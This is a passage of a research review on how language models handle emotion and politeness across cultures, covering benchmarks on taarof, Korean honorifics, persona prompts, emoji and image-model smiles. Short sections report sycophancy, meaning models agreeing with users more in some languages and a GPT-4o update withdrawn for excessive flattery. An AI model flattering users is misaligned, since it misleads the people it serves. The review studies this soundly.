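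The final set had 10,962 items, some with pictures, and the team tested 17 models on it. On the text questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest average accuracy, at 47%. Claude 4.5 Sonnet scored 62% in English and 30% in Japanese. The gap was smaller for GPT-4o, which scored 54% in English and 43% in Japanese. Scores were low partly because the screening removed the situations on which cultures probably agree. The screening also used two of the tested models, which may have raised or lowered those two models' scores.

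Dai and colleagues sorted the 14 emotions by valence and arousal and compared how often models and people chose each type. In general, the models chose high-arousal emotions too often and low-arousal ones too rarely. On the text questions, GPT-4o chose high-arousal positive emotions 14.2 percentage points more often than people did, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet chose high-arousal negative ones 10.6 points more often. The errors were close to zero in English, but in Japanese the models chose sadness and embarrassment about 20 points less often than people did.

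These results fit an English-speaking default better than a service persona. The models read emotion roughly as native English speakers do and apply similar readings to other cultures, and Claude's errors were not especially cheerful. However, the sorting of emotions is open to dispute because it counts surprise as pleasant and activated, and awe and desire as quiet. Reclassifying surprise alone could change the size of the lean, particularly for questions with pictures, where the models chose surprise too often.

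*ArtECulture* (2026), a benchmark for predicting people's emotional reactions to images in three cultures, also found that models performed best on Western cultures. Differences in prompt language did not fully explain the gap. Training a model on similar examples helped much more than adding cultural information to the prompt.

### Who wrote the account matters more than who reads it

Turdubaeva and Lee (2026), in *Dual Perspectives in Emotion Attribution*, tried to separate the culture of the person who has an emotion from that of the person who interprets it. They used students' short accounts of emotional events from 15 countries, with 350 accounts per country, 50 each for joy, fear, anger, sadness, disgust, shame and guilt. Six models, including GPT-4o, Qwen2 and DeepSeek, read every account 15 times, once as a person from each country, producing 472,500 answers.

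Joy was the easiest emotion for every model to identify. The models often confused guilt with shame and anger with disgust, and several labeled too many negative experiences as sadness. Mistral identified 95% of the sad accounts but also labeled so many others as sadness that the label was of little use.

The persona made almost no difference to overall accuracy. GPT-4o's average accuracy ranged from 72% to 75% across the 15 personas, compared with 62% to 80% across the countries that the accounts came from. Turdubaeva and Lee report that Chinese and Zambian accounts were consistently the hardest. In GPT-4o's results, this is clear for China, at 62%, but Zambia tied with Sweden at 69%. Malawi tied with Austria for the highest accuracy, so ranking countries by how much English text they produce would not explain the pattern.

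The researchers also checked whether scores were higher when the persona and the writer had the same nationality. GPT-4o playing a Chinese person scored 67% on Chinese accounts, five points above the average for all personas. Brazilian and Finnish personas did slightly worse than average on accounts from their own countries. Across all 15 countries, the advantage was only about 0.2 points.

The scoring makes even this hard to interpret. The model had to say what its persona would feel in the situation, but the correct answer was what the writer had felt. If a Swedish student felt guilty about an event that would make most Indians ashamed, a model playing an Indian would lose a point for an accurate answer. Only the pairs in which the persona and the writer share a nationality test whether the model is right about the persona's country.

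The accounts also date from the 1990s. Researchers collected them from university students, who mostly wrote in their own languages, and then translated them into English. The Chinese accounts may be hard because Chinese students describe emotions differently, because the translations are poor or because the accounts lack detail. Researchers would need the original texts and new readers from each country to separate these explanations. Even a perfect score would show only that a model could recognize how students in the 1990s labeled their experiences.

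### A shared structure of emotion

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AI shares emotion with humans across languages and cultures*, reached a more favorable conclusion by examining the internal activity of two small models, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B. They used sparse autoencoders to break this activity into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognizable concept. They found features that became active for words associated with 26 emotions, in English and Chinese.

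They then used the features to predict how people had rated 13,915 English words and 11,310 Chinese words for valence and arousal. The features common to both languages predicted the ratings about as well as the complete set. A predictor trained on ratings in one language also worked on words in the other, though less accurately. Valence was easier to predict than arousal.

This is consistent with the failures in the other tests. English and Chinese speakers probably agree that panic is unpleasant and a nap is calm, so a model that had learned only the English pattern would still predict many Chinese ratings correctly. Havaldar and colleagues found that non-English emotion words had drifted toward the English arrangement. That is compatible with a shared structure that gets the broad outline right but local differences wrong. Ratings of single words also contain no information about display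 rules, such as whether an employee should show pride to a superior.

Wu and colleagues also changed a model's emotional tone by adding the features for an emotion, such as fear or joy, to its internal activity while it was writing. The text became more fearful or joyful as they increased the features' strength. These two models could therefore write in many emotional tones, whatever their default.

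### What a persona prompt measures

Most of these studies measure what a model predicts a person of some nationality would feel or show, not how the model behaves toward a user. Testing its behavior would require examining the tone and politeness of its ordinary replies.

Two ways of asking about nationality can give opposite results. In the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, Gemini, DeepSeek and Phi made Americans more expressive than Latin Americans when they played the personas, but chose the Latin American more often when asked which person would be more expressive. Mistral and Qwen did the reverse, giving the correct result, that Latin Americans are more expressive, only when they played the personas. The language of the prompts also differed between the two tests, so the cause is unclear. Ranking the six models by one test gives nearly the opposite order from ranking them by the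 other.

The questions in which Belay and colleagues named no country come closer to testing a model's default. Asked in English how it would feel, GPT-4 agreed with the Mexican majority on 63% of questions and with the American majority on 58%. Both Claude models and Gemini 1.5 also matched Mexicans better than Americans. These results suggest that the models don't simply have American reactions. One likely reason for the closer match with Mexicans is that Mexican annotators chose "neutral" less often than Americans, so a model that readily names a feeling will agree with them more. Again, the models' answers were more emotional than those of the Americans in the study. However, the models were asked to imagine feeling something, which differs from observing the emotion in their replies.

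Persona prompts such as "a Mexican person" also leave out age, sex, class and region. Salvador's survey specified that people were talking to friends and family, but the shorter prompts in the other studies left out the audience too. If a model's answer differs from the national average, the model might have the norm wrong, or it might be portraying someone who differs from the average person in that country.

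The newest models in these tests, such as Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, already have successors. More recent evidence comes from *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026), a study of everyday norms in general. The researchers asked four frontier models to estimate how people in 90 societies would judge behavior in 150 everyday scenarios. Compared with survey ratings from those societies, the models severely underestimated how much cultures differ. They were most accurate about conspicuous differences, such as those over kissing and flirting, and their errors were somewhat smaller for more developed societies. Prompts in the local survey language modestly improved the estimates, unlike the Spanish prompts in the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues.

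## Politeness and emotional tone in what language models write

Language models thank users, praise their drafts, apologize for mistakes and turn down requests, and people in different countries expect them to do so in different ways. Much of the research on this relies on the politeness theory of the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, who published the standard account of it in 1987.

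### Warmth and restraint

Brown and Levinson start from "face", the public image that people want others to respect. In their account, everyone wants to be liked and to be free from interference. Positive politeness serves the wish to be liked, for example through compliments or interest in the other person's life. Negative politeness serves the wish for freedom through restraint, using hedges, apologies and indirect requests. Speakers take more care when the listener is a stranger or a superior, or when they are asking for a lot. They can also speak bluntly or only hint at what they mean.

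Suppose an employee asks a colleague to check a long report by tomorrow morning, and the colleague can't do it.

| Style | Refusal |
|---|---|
| Blunt | "No, I can't." |
| Positive politeness | "I love reading your reports, but I'm swamped tonight! Let's do the next one together." |
| Negative politeness | "I'm very sorry, but I'm afraid I may not be able to manage it by then." |
| Hint | "Tomorrow is a little…" |

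The hint imitates a common Japanese refusal, in which the speaker says *chotto* ("a little") and leaves the sentence unfinished. Braun (2026) points out in *Interpretable Cross-Lingual Alignment in Small Language Models* that readers can't tell from a translation alone that this is a refusal. The cheerful version with the exclamation mark is the closest written equivalent of the broad smile in Gurfinkel's essay.

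In the late 1980s, the linguists Sachiko Ide and Yoshiko Matsumoto objected that Brown and Levinson's theory of politeness does not fit Japanese. The theory describes a speaker who picks a strategy to avoid offending someone. But Japanese speakers have to choose a level of politeness even to say that today is Saturday, which imposes on nobody. The right choice depends on the standing of the people involved, so being polite largely means recognizing what the situation requires. Gu Yueguo raised a related objection about Chinese in 1990. A Chinese host who keeps pressing an invitation on a reluctant guest is being polite, although by Brown and Levinson's account the host is restricting the guest's freedom.

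The distinction between warmth and restraint still helps describe wording. But the objection implies that a model can produce a perfectly polite sentence at the wrong moment, so a test of politeness also has to check whether the model uses polite forms when they are expected.

### More hedging than people use

The cheerful-assistant hypothesis predicts that models will rely heavily on positive politeness. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (Zhao and Hawkins, 2025) found otherwise in English. The study collected replies from 156 people and from GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to scenarios in which someone asks for an opinion on their own work, such as a song or a presentation. Each scenario gave the true opinion of the person replying, from zero to three hearts, and most also gave a goal, which was to be informative, to make the asker feel good,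 or both.

Both people and models used more positive politeness when the speaker liked the work more. People also hedged less as their opinion of the work improved, but the models kept hedging even when they praised it highly. The models' vocabulary was more formal, with words like "fabulous" and "excellent" where people wrote "awesome" and "great". The overall difference in strategies was small but statistically significant. Human judges preferred the models' replies 66% of the time.

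In a separate experiment, 11 models chose from eight set phrases, such as "was good" and "wasn't terrible". When the scenario gave no goal, the choices of ten models least resembled those they made when the goal was to make the person feel good. GPT-4o's choices with no goal correlated at 0.99 with those it made when the goal was to be informative, and at 0.31 with those it made when the goal was to be kind. This is evidence that models don't always flatter by default. However, the models were choosing lines for a character in a story, and they may flatter a real user more.

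### Taarof

Taarof is a Persian ritual of offering and declining, in which people often say something other than what they mean. If an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger "Be my guest this time," the passenger should insist on paying. *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl et al., 2025) presents a test built from 450 such situations. Each specifies a place, roles for the user and the model, and the user's opening words. For example, a boss getting up for coffee asks an employee, played by the model, whether he wants some, and the employee should decline at first.

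Taarof was expected in about 70% of the scenarios and inappropriate in the rest. For instance, if an employee brings a traditional tea to a meeting, the chief executive should accept it, because declining could seem disrespectful. The researchers took the rules from 15 academic and cultural references, and five native speakers reviewed the scenarios. GPT-4 judged whether each reply met the written expectation, and it agreed with human judgments on 94% of a sample of 50 replies.

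| Who answered | Correct when taarof was due | Correct when it was not |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models, range | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The five models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, DeepSeek V3, Llama 3 8B and Dorna, a version of Llama trained further on Persian text. Gohari Sadr and colleagues attribute the pattern to a bias toward Western directness. Both the models and the non-Iranians responded like someone who takes every offer at face value, who will usually be right when taarof is out of place and wrong when it is due. With only 11 people in each group, the human percentages are rough, but the gap between native speakers and the models is too large to be explained by the small samples.

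The comparison shows that the models respond like outsiders, but not necessarily like Americans in particular, because people in many countries would accept a cup of coffee at the first offer.

A general politeness classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as at least somewhat polite, but only 41.7% were correct when taarof was expected. In one scenario, the model plays a footballer whose opponent praises his winning goal. Llama 3 answered that it was thrilled and that its team deserved the victory, whereas Persian etiquette calls for playing down the compliment. A service persona could easily make this mistake, since enthusiastic thanks are usually a safe reply to praise in English.

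GPT-4o also gave bad reasons for some correct answers. It was right 43.6% of the time when the user was a woman and 30.9% when the user was a man. In one reply, it turned down a woman's offer to pay for dinner because the man customarily pays, although the ritual requires some insistence over the bill from both sexes.

### Naming Iran, writing in Persian and further training

Gurfinkel claimed that a model's default persists when the user names another culture, and the taarof test supports this for text. All the standard prompts were in English and said that the scene was in Iran. When the researchers removed the mention of Iran, the scores of GPT-4o, Claude and DeepSeek hardly changed, so naming the country had done little to move these models off their default. Naming it did help Llama 3, which scored 11.7 points lower without it.

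Translating the scenarios into Persian made much more difference. DeepSeek V3's score rose from 36.6% to 68.6% in scenarios where taarof was expected, and GPT-4o's rose by 33 points. These models had evidently learned a good deal about taarof that didn't show in their English responses. Spanish prompts had the opposite effect in the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, so prompting in the local language doesn't reliably help.

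Gohari Sadr and colleagues also tried to teach Llama 3 the ritual of taarof. Putting 12 worked examples in the prompt raised its accuracy when taarof was called for from 37% to 58%. Training it on pairs of better and worse replies, a method called direct preference optimization, worked best. On scenarios held back from training, its correct answers rose from 29 to 62 out of 78 (79.5%), close to the native speakers' score. It also improved slightly when taarof was not called for, from 17 to 19 out of 27, so it had not just learned to decline everything.

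This shows that a small model can learn a specific ritual from a few hundred examples. It is weaker evidence that the model learned Persian manners in general, because the training and test scenarios came from the same list of rules. GPT-4 also wrote variations on the scenarios and some of the training replies, and judged the results.

### Speech levels in Korean and Japanese

In Korean, sentence endings show how formally the speaker is addressing the listener. *LoCar* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 11 models could keep to one level of formality while acting as a car's voice assistant. The three levels were a formal polite one for announcements and first meetings, an informal polite one for most everyday conversation, and a casual one for close friends and family. A reply failed if even one sentence had the wrong ending.

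| Model | Formal polite | Informal polite | Casual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82% | 86% | 100% |
| GPT-5.1 | 71% | 81% | 99% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 49% | 83% | 96% |
| HCX-007 (Korean) | 24% | 22% | 75% |
| Kanana 1.5 (Korean) | 29% | 7% | 77% |
| Average of all 11 | 65% | 47% | 85% |

The last row is calculated from the 11 models' scores because the averages printed in the paper don't match them. Models often mixed the two polite levels. Koreans also do this in relaxed but polite conversation, so many of these failures would probably sound uneven to a driver rather than rude. The five models from Korean developers in the results scored lower on the informal polite level than the other six, averaging 27% against 64%.

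Jeong and colleagues told each model which level to use, so they tested whether models could produce it, not whether they knew when to use it. Such tests are common because form is much easier to score. *KITE* (2025), another Korean benchmark, includes switching between honorific and informal speech. The paper explains that the benchmark uses features of language that a program can verify, because cultural context is hard to check by rule.

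Braun came closer to testing whether a model uses a form when the situation calls for it. He used a Japanese model with only 1.5 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and wrote 56 pairs of situations for each of four features of Japanese. In the honorifics set, the two situations differed in the relationship between speaker and listener, as when a junior employee addresses a client's senior manager. Braun then checked which of two prepared continuations the model assigned a higher probability. The more probable continuation changed with the situation in 93% of the pairs, so even this small model had learned that rank affects wording.

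For indirect refusals, the preference changed in only 43% of the pairs. Braun attributes this partly to his materials, in which politeness varied with the length of the continuation. The honorifics result is also limited, because choosing between two prepared continuations is easier than writing a suitable one.

Users often leave out facts that a model needs. For example, a request to translate an email into Japanese doesn't reveal whether the sender outranks the recipient. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (2025) compares such a request with prompts which explain that an American subordinate is writing to a Japanese supervisor. *PragAlign* (2026) describes a reply assistant for Chinese and Japanese that asks the user for a missing fact, such as the relationship or the audience, if the answer could change the reply. The assistant doesn't infer the right reply directly from a cultural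 label, which is sensible because the label "Japanese" doesn't determine the right verb form.

### Emotion in American and Chinese posts

To judge whether a model writes too excitedly for some readers, researchers need to know how excitedly those readers write. In *Language-based Valence and Arousal Expressions between the United States and China*, Cho, Pang and colleagues (2025) compared English posts on X (formerly Twitter) by users in the United States with Mandarin posts on Weibo, a similar Chinese platform. They matched 2,191 users on each platform by age and gender. They scored each post for valence and arousal by averaging the scores of its words, which came from a dictionary of more than 20,000 words.

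On both X and Weibo, the more pleasant or unpleasant a post was, the higher its arousal. Arousal rose faster on X, by about 0.18 per unit of pleasantness compared with 0.09 on Weibo, and by 0.57 per unit of unpleasantness compared with 0.40. American users therefore wrote more intensely than Chinese users about both good and bad things, favoring words like "awesome" and "amazing" for the good and swearing for the bad.

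This suggests a way to tell an American default from a service persona. A model that wrote like these Americans would be intense about both good and bad news, while a service persona would be intense only about good news. Anyone could score a model's replies with the same dictionary. But a reply to a request is a different kind of writing from a public post, and few people would want an assistant to swear as much as X users do.

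The comparison is dated, since the posts are from 2016 or earlier, and it has some technical weaknesses. The Chinese dictionary is a translation of the English one, so each Chinese word has the arousal score of its English equivalent, even if Chinese readers would rate it differently. Cho and colleagues also couldn't reliably process emoji. This may matter more for Weibo, where they found users tended to express pleasant feelings less explicitly, including through emoji.

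### The tone of replies in different languages

In *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation*, Won and Hu (2026) compared advice from eight models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, in 13 languages. They took 600 English questions about work, friends, relationships and family from an online forum and translated them into the other 12 languages. The models answered in each language, and the researchers analyzed English translations of the answers. GPT-4o rated how openly each answer expressed emotion, and a word-counting program measured positive tone. In a separate task, the models chose whether to confront the other person, take a less direct approach, or withdraw.

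The table shows results by language group. The first two columns give the difference from English answers in standardized units, where a negative number means less emotion or a less positive tone.

| Language of the answer | Emotional expressiveness | Positive tone | Advised confrontation |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0 | 0 | 34.1% |
| Spanish, Italian, Portuguese | −0.20 | −0.05 | 30.7% |
| German, Dutch, Swedish | −0.27 | 0.01 | 34.1% |
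| Arabic, Persian, Turkish | −0.32 | 0.08 | 27.5% |
| Chinese, Japanese, Korean | −0.40 | −0.05 | 23.0% |

The models expressed the most emotion in English and the least in the East Asian languages, where they also recommended confrontation least often. They therefore don't simply translate an American manner into every language. However, their tone was almost equally positive in every language group. A service persona would produce this pattern, since it would stay equally pleasant while other aspects of the writing changed.

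Other explanations are possible. Translation into English may have removed some of the emotion, and asking the same questions in every language would tend to keep the tone similar. Won and Hu did not compare the answers with advice from native speakers, so it is unknown whether the Korean answers were reserved enough for Koreans, or too reserved. The drop in expressiveness also varied by model, averaging 0.42 for GPT-5.5 and 0.16 for Claude Opus 4.6 across the 12 languages.

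When Won and Hu told the models to answer in English as a native speaker of each language, the answers had a more positive tone but expressed less emotion than answers written in that language. A researcher who used only these persona prompts would conclude that the models take a more positive tone for speakers of other languages.

Other evidence suggests that models can show too little warmth. *I Understand How You Feel* (2026) tested replies, in English and Japanese, to people describing their feelings. The models scored well on respect and safety but lower on warmth and on acknowledging what the person felt, and their scores on these two measures were worse in Japanese. Human-written replies scored highest on most measures. A standard that rewards explicit talk about feelings may suit some cultures better than others, so the lower Japanese scores don't necessarily mean that Japanese users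 would be dissatisfied.

Stock phrases make warmth harder to measure. *Not What, But How* (2026) used a language model to judge whether three models' answers to questions about different countries showed validation, empathy and emotion. Answers from Google's Gemma had a validating tone but were not always empathetic or emotional. The researchers suspect that the judge counted phrases such as "I would be happy to try to help you" as validation, though they are more typical of customer service than of emotional expression.

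Researchers have given some attention to emoji, but mostly to those the user asks for. In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) asked eight models to summarize sentences in Bangla, English and Hindi with one to five emoji. Grok 4 Fast used 2.6 on average, while Gemma 3 27B used almost five. The models drew on nearly the same emoji in all three languages, but a program trained to infer emotions from the emoji in one language did much worse in another. Sadab and Sakhawat conclude that the same emoji mean different things in different languages. However, the sentences came from separate collections that differed in topic and style, which may explain part of the drop.

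The three Bangla-speaking raters also disagreed about how many emoji were desirable, so even within one language, no single number would suit everyone. One rater gave clearly higher scores to replies with more emoji, and another showed no such preference.

A model can also please users by agreeing with them, whatever its tone. According to *Investigating the Influence of Language on Sycophantic Behavior of Multilingual LLMs* (2026), models agreed with users more readily in Arabic and some other languages than in English. *Extending Beacon to Hindi* (2026) found more agreement-seeking in Hindi than in English across four models. In a small check on one of these models, literal translations of the English prompts produced about as much agreement-seeking as the originals. The increase appeared only when the researchers adapted the content to Indian settings.

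Comparisons across languages also need to use equally polite prompts. In *No Universal Courtesy*, Mehta, Saxena and colleagues (2026) found that polite prompts improved replies by up to 11%, but the effect varied by model and across English, Hindi and Spanish. Counts of exclamation marks, apologies and compliments in ordinary replies in each language would be more direct evidence of a default tone, but such counts appear to be scarce.

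### What developers ask for

Developers also influence tone through written instructions. In May 2025, Anthropic published the system prompt (the instructions a model receives before a conversation) for its Claude 4 models. It included instructions not to begin a reply by calling a question good, great or fascinating, and to avoid emoji unless the user asked for them or had just used one. In its Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, OpenAI instructs them not to be sycophantic. In April 2025, the company withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it had made the model too flattering.

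These instructions discourage a gushing, customer-service tone, and the companies probably wrote them because their models tended toward it. They may explain why tests of different models, or of the same model with and without its system prompt, disagree about how warm the default is. But a rule against opening with praise is also a cultural choice. It suits users who find compliments from a machine insincere, but the replies may seem abrupt to people who expect courtesies before business.

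Settings can help with such differences in taste. Since December 2025, ChatGPT users have been able to ask for more or less warmth, enthusiasm and emoji. However, these settings control how much warmth a reply contains, while taarof and honorifics also depend on who is speaking to whom and at what point in the conversation. If an Iranian user turned up the warmth, the model might only accept a first offer of coffee more enthusiastically, when taarof calls for declining it.

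## What produces the defaults: model origin, prompt language and training

A model's manner might depend on its developer's country or on the language of the prompt. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (Hu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested both ideas by giving American and Chinese models the same tasks in English and Chinese.

### American and Chinese models compared

OpenAI's GPT-4o and Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 answered questions and judged photographs, while OpenAI's DALL·E 3 and Baidu's iRAG-1.0 drew pictures. Four of the eight tasks concerned emotion. Based on affect valuation theory, the researchers expected Americans to favor excitement and East Asians to favor calm. The American models should therefore lean toward excitement if the developer's country matters, and English prompts should push both countries' models toward excitement if the prompt's language matters.

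In the drawing task, each model had to imagine being human and draw a situation from the past five years in which it had succeeded or failed at an important goal. Two AI judges, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen-VL-Max, labeled the pictures as positive, negative or neutral and as high or low in arousal (energy). For the success scenes, DALL·E 3 drew 113 high-arousal positive pictures and iRAG drew 79.

The paper doesn't say how many pictures these counts are out of. The method section reports 100 runs for each combination of model and language, but that number doesn't reproduce the published chi-square statistics, which depend on the total. A total of 120 success pictures per model does. Of the 240 pictures, 192 would then be high-arousal positive and 48 would not, and the standard formula with Yates's correction gives:

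χ² = 240 × (113 − 79 − 1)² ÷ (192 × 48) = 28.36

This is the published value. The same total, with 120 failure pictures per model as well, reproduces the other six chi-square values for this task. The 120 could also be 60 pictures counted once for each judge, which would make the results look more certain than they are. The percentages below assume a total of 120.

| Scene and label | DALL·E 3 | iRAG-1.0 |
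|---|---|---|
| Success: positive, high arousal | 113 (94%) | 79 (66%) |
| Success: positive, low arousal | 2 (2%) | 41 (34%) |
| Failure: negative, high arousal | 25 (21%) | 9 (8%) |
| Failure: negative, low arousal | 49 (41%) | 49 (41%) |
| Failure: not labeled negative | 46 (38%) | 62 (52%) |

The success scenes match the expected difference between the countries, although most of the Chinese model's pictures were scored as excited too. More surprisingly, the judges labeled almost half of the failure pictures as neutral or positive (last row, calculated from the others). Either the image models softened the failures or the judges missed them. The judges also scored the energy of the whole picture, so a calm face among fireworks could count as excited.

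Prompt language had the opposite effect of what was expected. Chinese prompts produced more high-arousal success pictures than English ones (105 against 87) and fewer low-arousal ones (12 against 31). But this may be weak evidence about the effect of language. Urman and colleagues found that DALL·E 3's hidden rewriting step turned every prompt into English, so the image model probably never received the Chinese text. The judges' instructions also switched language with the prompt, which could have affected the labels.

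### Faces and questionnaires

The difference between the American and Chinese models reversed in the other tasks. Asked which of two faces it would rather be, ERNIE chose the one with the bigger smile 78% of the time, and GPT-4o 60% of the time. GPT-4o's rate is not far from the 50% expected by chance, so it may reflect weak preferences more than a preference for restraint. GPT-4o also chose the face with the bigger smile as the calmer one 46% of the time, while ERNIE almost never did.

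The models also filled in a 39-item version of the ideal affect questionnaire.

| Model | Prompt language | Ideal excitement | Ideal calm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE 4.5 | Chinese | 4.36 | 4.83 |
| ERNIE 4.5 | English | 4.93 | 5.00 |
| GPT-4o | Chinese | 3.89 | 4.61 |
| GPT-4o | English | 4.11 | 4.87 |

Averaged over both languages, ERNIE rated excited states higher than GPT-4o did (4.65 against 4.00), and it also rated calm states higher. When the models were asked to describe an ideal state in their own words, ERNIE used an average of 1.88 excited words and 4.02 calm words, while GPT-4o used 0.06 and 0.71.

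A simple explanation based on national origin therefore fails, at least for this pair of companies. It also did poorly outside emotion. For example, East Asians tend to group objects by relationship, such as a seagull with the sky, while Americans tend to group them by category. Yet GPT-4o chose more relational pairings than ERNIE did. Other models also share defaults across borders, such as the four Western and four Chinese image models in *Happy Young Women, Grumpy Old Men?*, which mostly drew angry people as men.

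English prompts raised the ratings of both excitement and calm. The direction of this effect matches the larger body of human data: in the meta-analysis by Tsai and colleagues, European Americans valued both kinds of state more than East Asians did. Hu and colleagues treat the effect as a departure from human culture because they expected English to raise excitement and Chinese to raise calm. The differences between languages were about 0.9 standard deviations for both states, roughly three times the human difference for excitement and six times for calm. These figures are inflated because repeated runs of one model vary less than a population does.

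### The service persona hypothesis

Hu and colleagues propose that preference tuning teaches models to act like helpful assistants who rate every pleasant state as highly as possible, and that this "service persona camouflage" hides cultural differences the models learned earlier. Their main evidence is that ERNIE, when prompted in English, rated ideal calm 5.00, the top of the scale, in every run, whereas people's answers would vary.

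This result came from one of four combinations of model and language. GPT-4o's ratings of excitement stayed well below the maximum in both languages. Its open-ended answers contained hardly any emotional words, which is also odd for a persona that is supposed to be extremely positive. The claim that people trade off excitement against calm is doubtful too, since someone can want a lot of both.

The lack of variation is weaker evidence than it looks. Every run used the same description, as in the study by Bhattacharyya and colleagues, and most people often want to feel calm. A model that always gave the most likely answer would produce the same score every time without imitating a shop assistant. Preference tuning may well have made the answers more uniform, but uniform answers need not be cheerful. The questionnaire also measures what an imagined person would like to feel, whereas a service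 manner is about how someone treats a customer.

The design can't isolate a cause either. ERNIE and GPT-4o differ in training data, size and tuning as well as country of origin, and another Chinese model might have scored below GPT-4o. The researchers identified the service persona in a post hoc analysis, so it needs testing on new data. They used one prompt per task and did not check the AI judges against human coders. The judges labeled the pictures and counted the emotional words, but they could not have affected the score of 5.00, which came directly from the questionnaire.

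Hu and colleagues did not compare any model with its version from before preference tuning. If the untuned version of ERNIE gave varied, culturally distinct answers and the tuned version gave fives, the word "camouflage" would be justified. If both gave fives, the cause would have to be something earlier, such as the training text.

### Photographs, captions and filters

The earliest possible cause in an image model is training data full of posed, smiling photographs. Captions could strengthen the effect. A caption such as "a nurse at work" usually doesn't mention the nurse's smile, so the model may learn to link smiling with the word "nurse" and produce a smiling nurse even when the prompt doesn't mention a smile.

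This is plausible but still conjecture. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have counted smiles in a training set by country, or trained the same model on two sets with different shares of smiles. There is better evidence that image models learn other national associations. When Urman and colleagues gave two open image models prompts about India without automatic rewriting, the pictures still contained bindis, dhotis and curry.

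Developers often filter image collections before training, and some filters favor attractive pictures. One widely used filter, the LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, scores each image for beauty. According to *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), developers used it to select training images for Stable Diffusion, and the ratings that shaped it came largely from English-speaking photographers and Western AI enthusiasts. If those raters liked smiling portraits, their taste could have affected the images the model produces for every user.

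*The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (2026), an audit of the predictor, found that filtering images at a common cutoff score was more likely to keep those whose captions mention women and to remove those whose captions mention men. Women smile more than men in many collections of photographs, so this filtering would probably raise the share of smiles even if expression did not affect the predictor's scores. This is an inference, because the audit's published findings concern captions, not faces.

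A direct test gives less support to the idea that the LAION predictor favors smiles. Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett (2026), in *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards*, used software to change one of 40 features at a time, including the smile, in 100 celebrity portraits. They measured how strongly each change correlated with the score. For the LAION predictor, the five strongest features were blond hair, a pointy nose, earrings, arched eyebrows and a mustache, which lowered the score. Smiling was not among them. The fifth feature's correlation was 0.31 in magnitude, so smiling could still have a modest effect, but it isn't what this filter mainly selects for.

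Newer models may use filters that favor different images. The *ERNIE-Image Technical Report* (2026) criticizes the LAION predictor for giving high scores to anime and casual snapshots, and describes a scoring model tuned on the developer's own annotations. Such a filter could introduce another local taste, that of the company's annotators, but the effect on smiles is unknown.

### Prompts rewritten out of sight

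A commercial system can also add a smile after training, when it rewrites the user's prompt. Alsudais (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models and Their Representation of People from Different Nationalities*, collected such rewrites while testing how DALL·E 3 and Gemini 3 Pro depict people from 206 nationalities. Each model generated one picture of each nationality in each of five everyday activities, 2,060 pictures in total. Only OpenAI's system disclosed its rewritten prompts.

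One of the original prompts was for a couple from Saudi Arabia cooking a meal at home. The rewritten version added traditional clothes, geometric patterns and the words "The couple looks happy, sharing fond smiles". Alsudais grouped the sentences in the rewritten prompts by meaning and found that emotional states were a recurring theme, with words such as "joy", "love", "warmth" and "laughter".

The study's main subject was clothing, and 28.4% of the pictures showed traditional dress. The word "traditional" appeared in 50.3% of the rewritten prompts behind those DALL·E 3 pictures, but in only 16.6% of the others. This correlation doesn't establish a cause, because the image model might have drawn the clothes even without that word.

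Urman and colleagues tested the effect of prompt rewriting on two open image models that do no rewriting of their own. They gave each model original and rewritten versions of prompts naming the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia or India. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of the Australian pictures, and pubs and cobblestones of the British ones, only with the rewritten prompts. Each model had the same settings for both versions, so the rewriting caused the difference.

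These studies provide direct evidence that rewriting can add a smile to a prompt and that details added this way can appear in the picture. They don't establish how often rewriting adds smiles, or whether it adds more for some countries than for others. Both would be easy to check by counting the words for smiling and laughing in the rewritten prompts that Urman and colleagues have released.

If those words turn out to be common, some of the smiles in generated pictures could come from the cheerful style of the language model that rewrites the prompts. DALL·E 3 might then draw different expressions from an image model without a rewriting step, even if both were trained on the same photographs. The rewriting could also partly explain why DALL·E 3 drew more excited success scenes than iRAG, because Hu and colleagues tested the whole system and not the image model alone.

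### English inside the model

Hu and colleagues also cite research suggesting that language models process many languages through shared internal concepts that are closest to English. A Japanese question about pride might then activate something like the English concept of pride before the model answers in Japanese. This would fit Havaldar and colleagues' finding that an older model's arrangement of emotion words was pulled toward English.

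The idea that English-centered processing shapes emotional manner in current models remains conjecture. Hu and colleagues compared only outputs, which can't show what happened inside the model. Their results also count against the strongest version of the idea, that every prompt leads to the same English-centered processing. If that were true, changing the prompt language should have made little difference, but it changed the ratings of both models. Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that switching from Spanish to English prompts changed the models' answers.

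A better test would change the model's internal features directly. Wu and colleagues have already changed the emotional tone of a model's text by strengthening its features for joy or fear. Researchers could check whether a Japanese prompt activates features similar to those activated by its English translation, then suppress the English-like ones and see whether the reply becomes more typical of Japanese writers.

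### What raters and users reward

The clearest evidence about preference tuning comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a scorer to predict which chatbot replies users would give a heart, or "Love" reaction. They then tuned three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with the same training for helpfulness and safety, but gave the predicted hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

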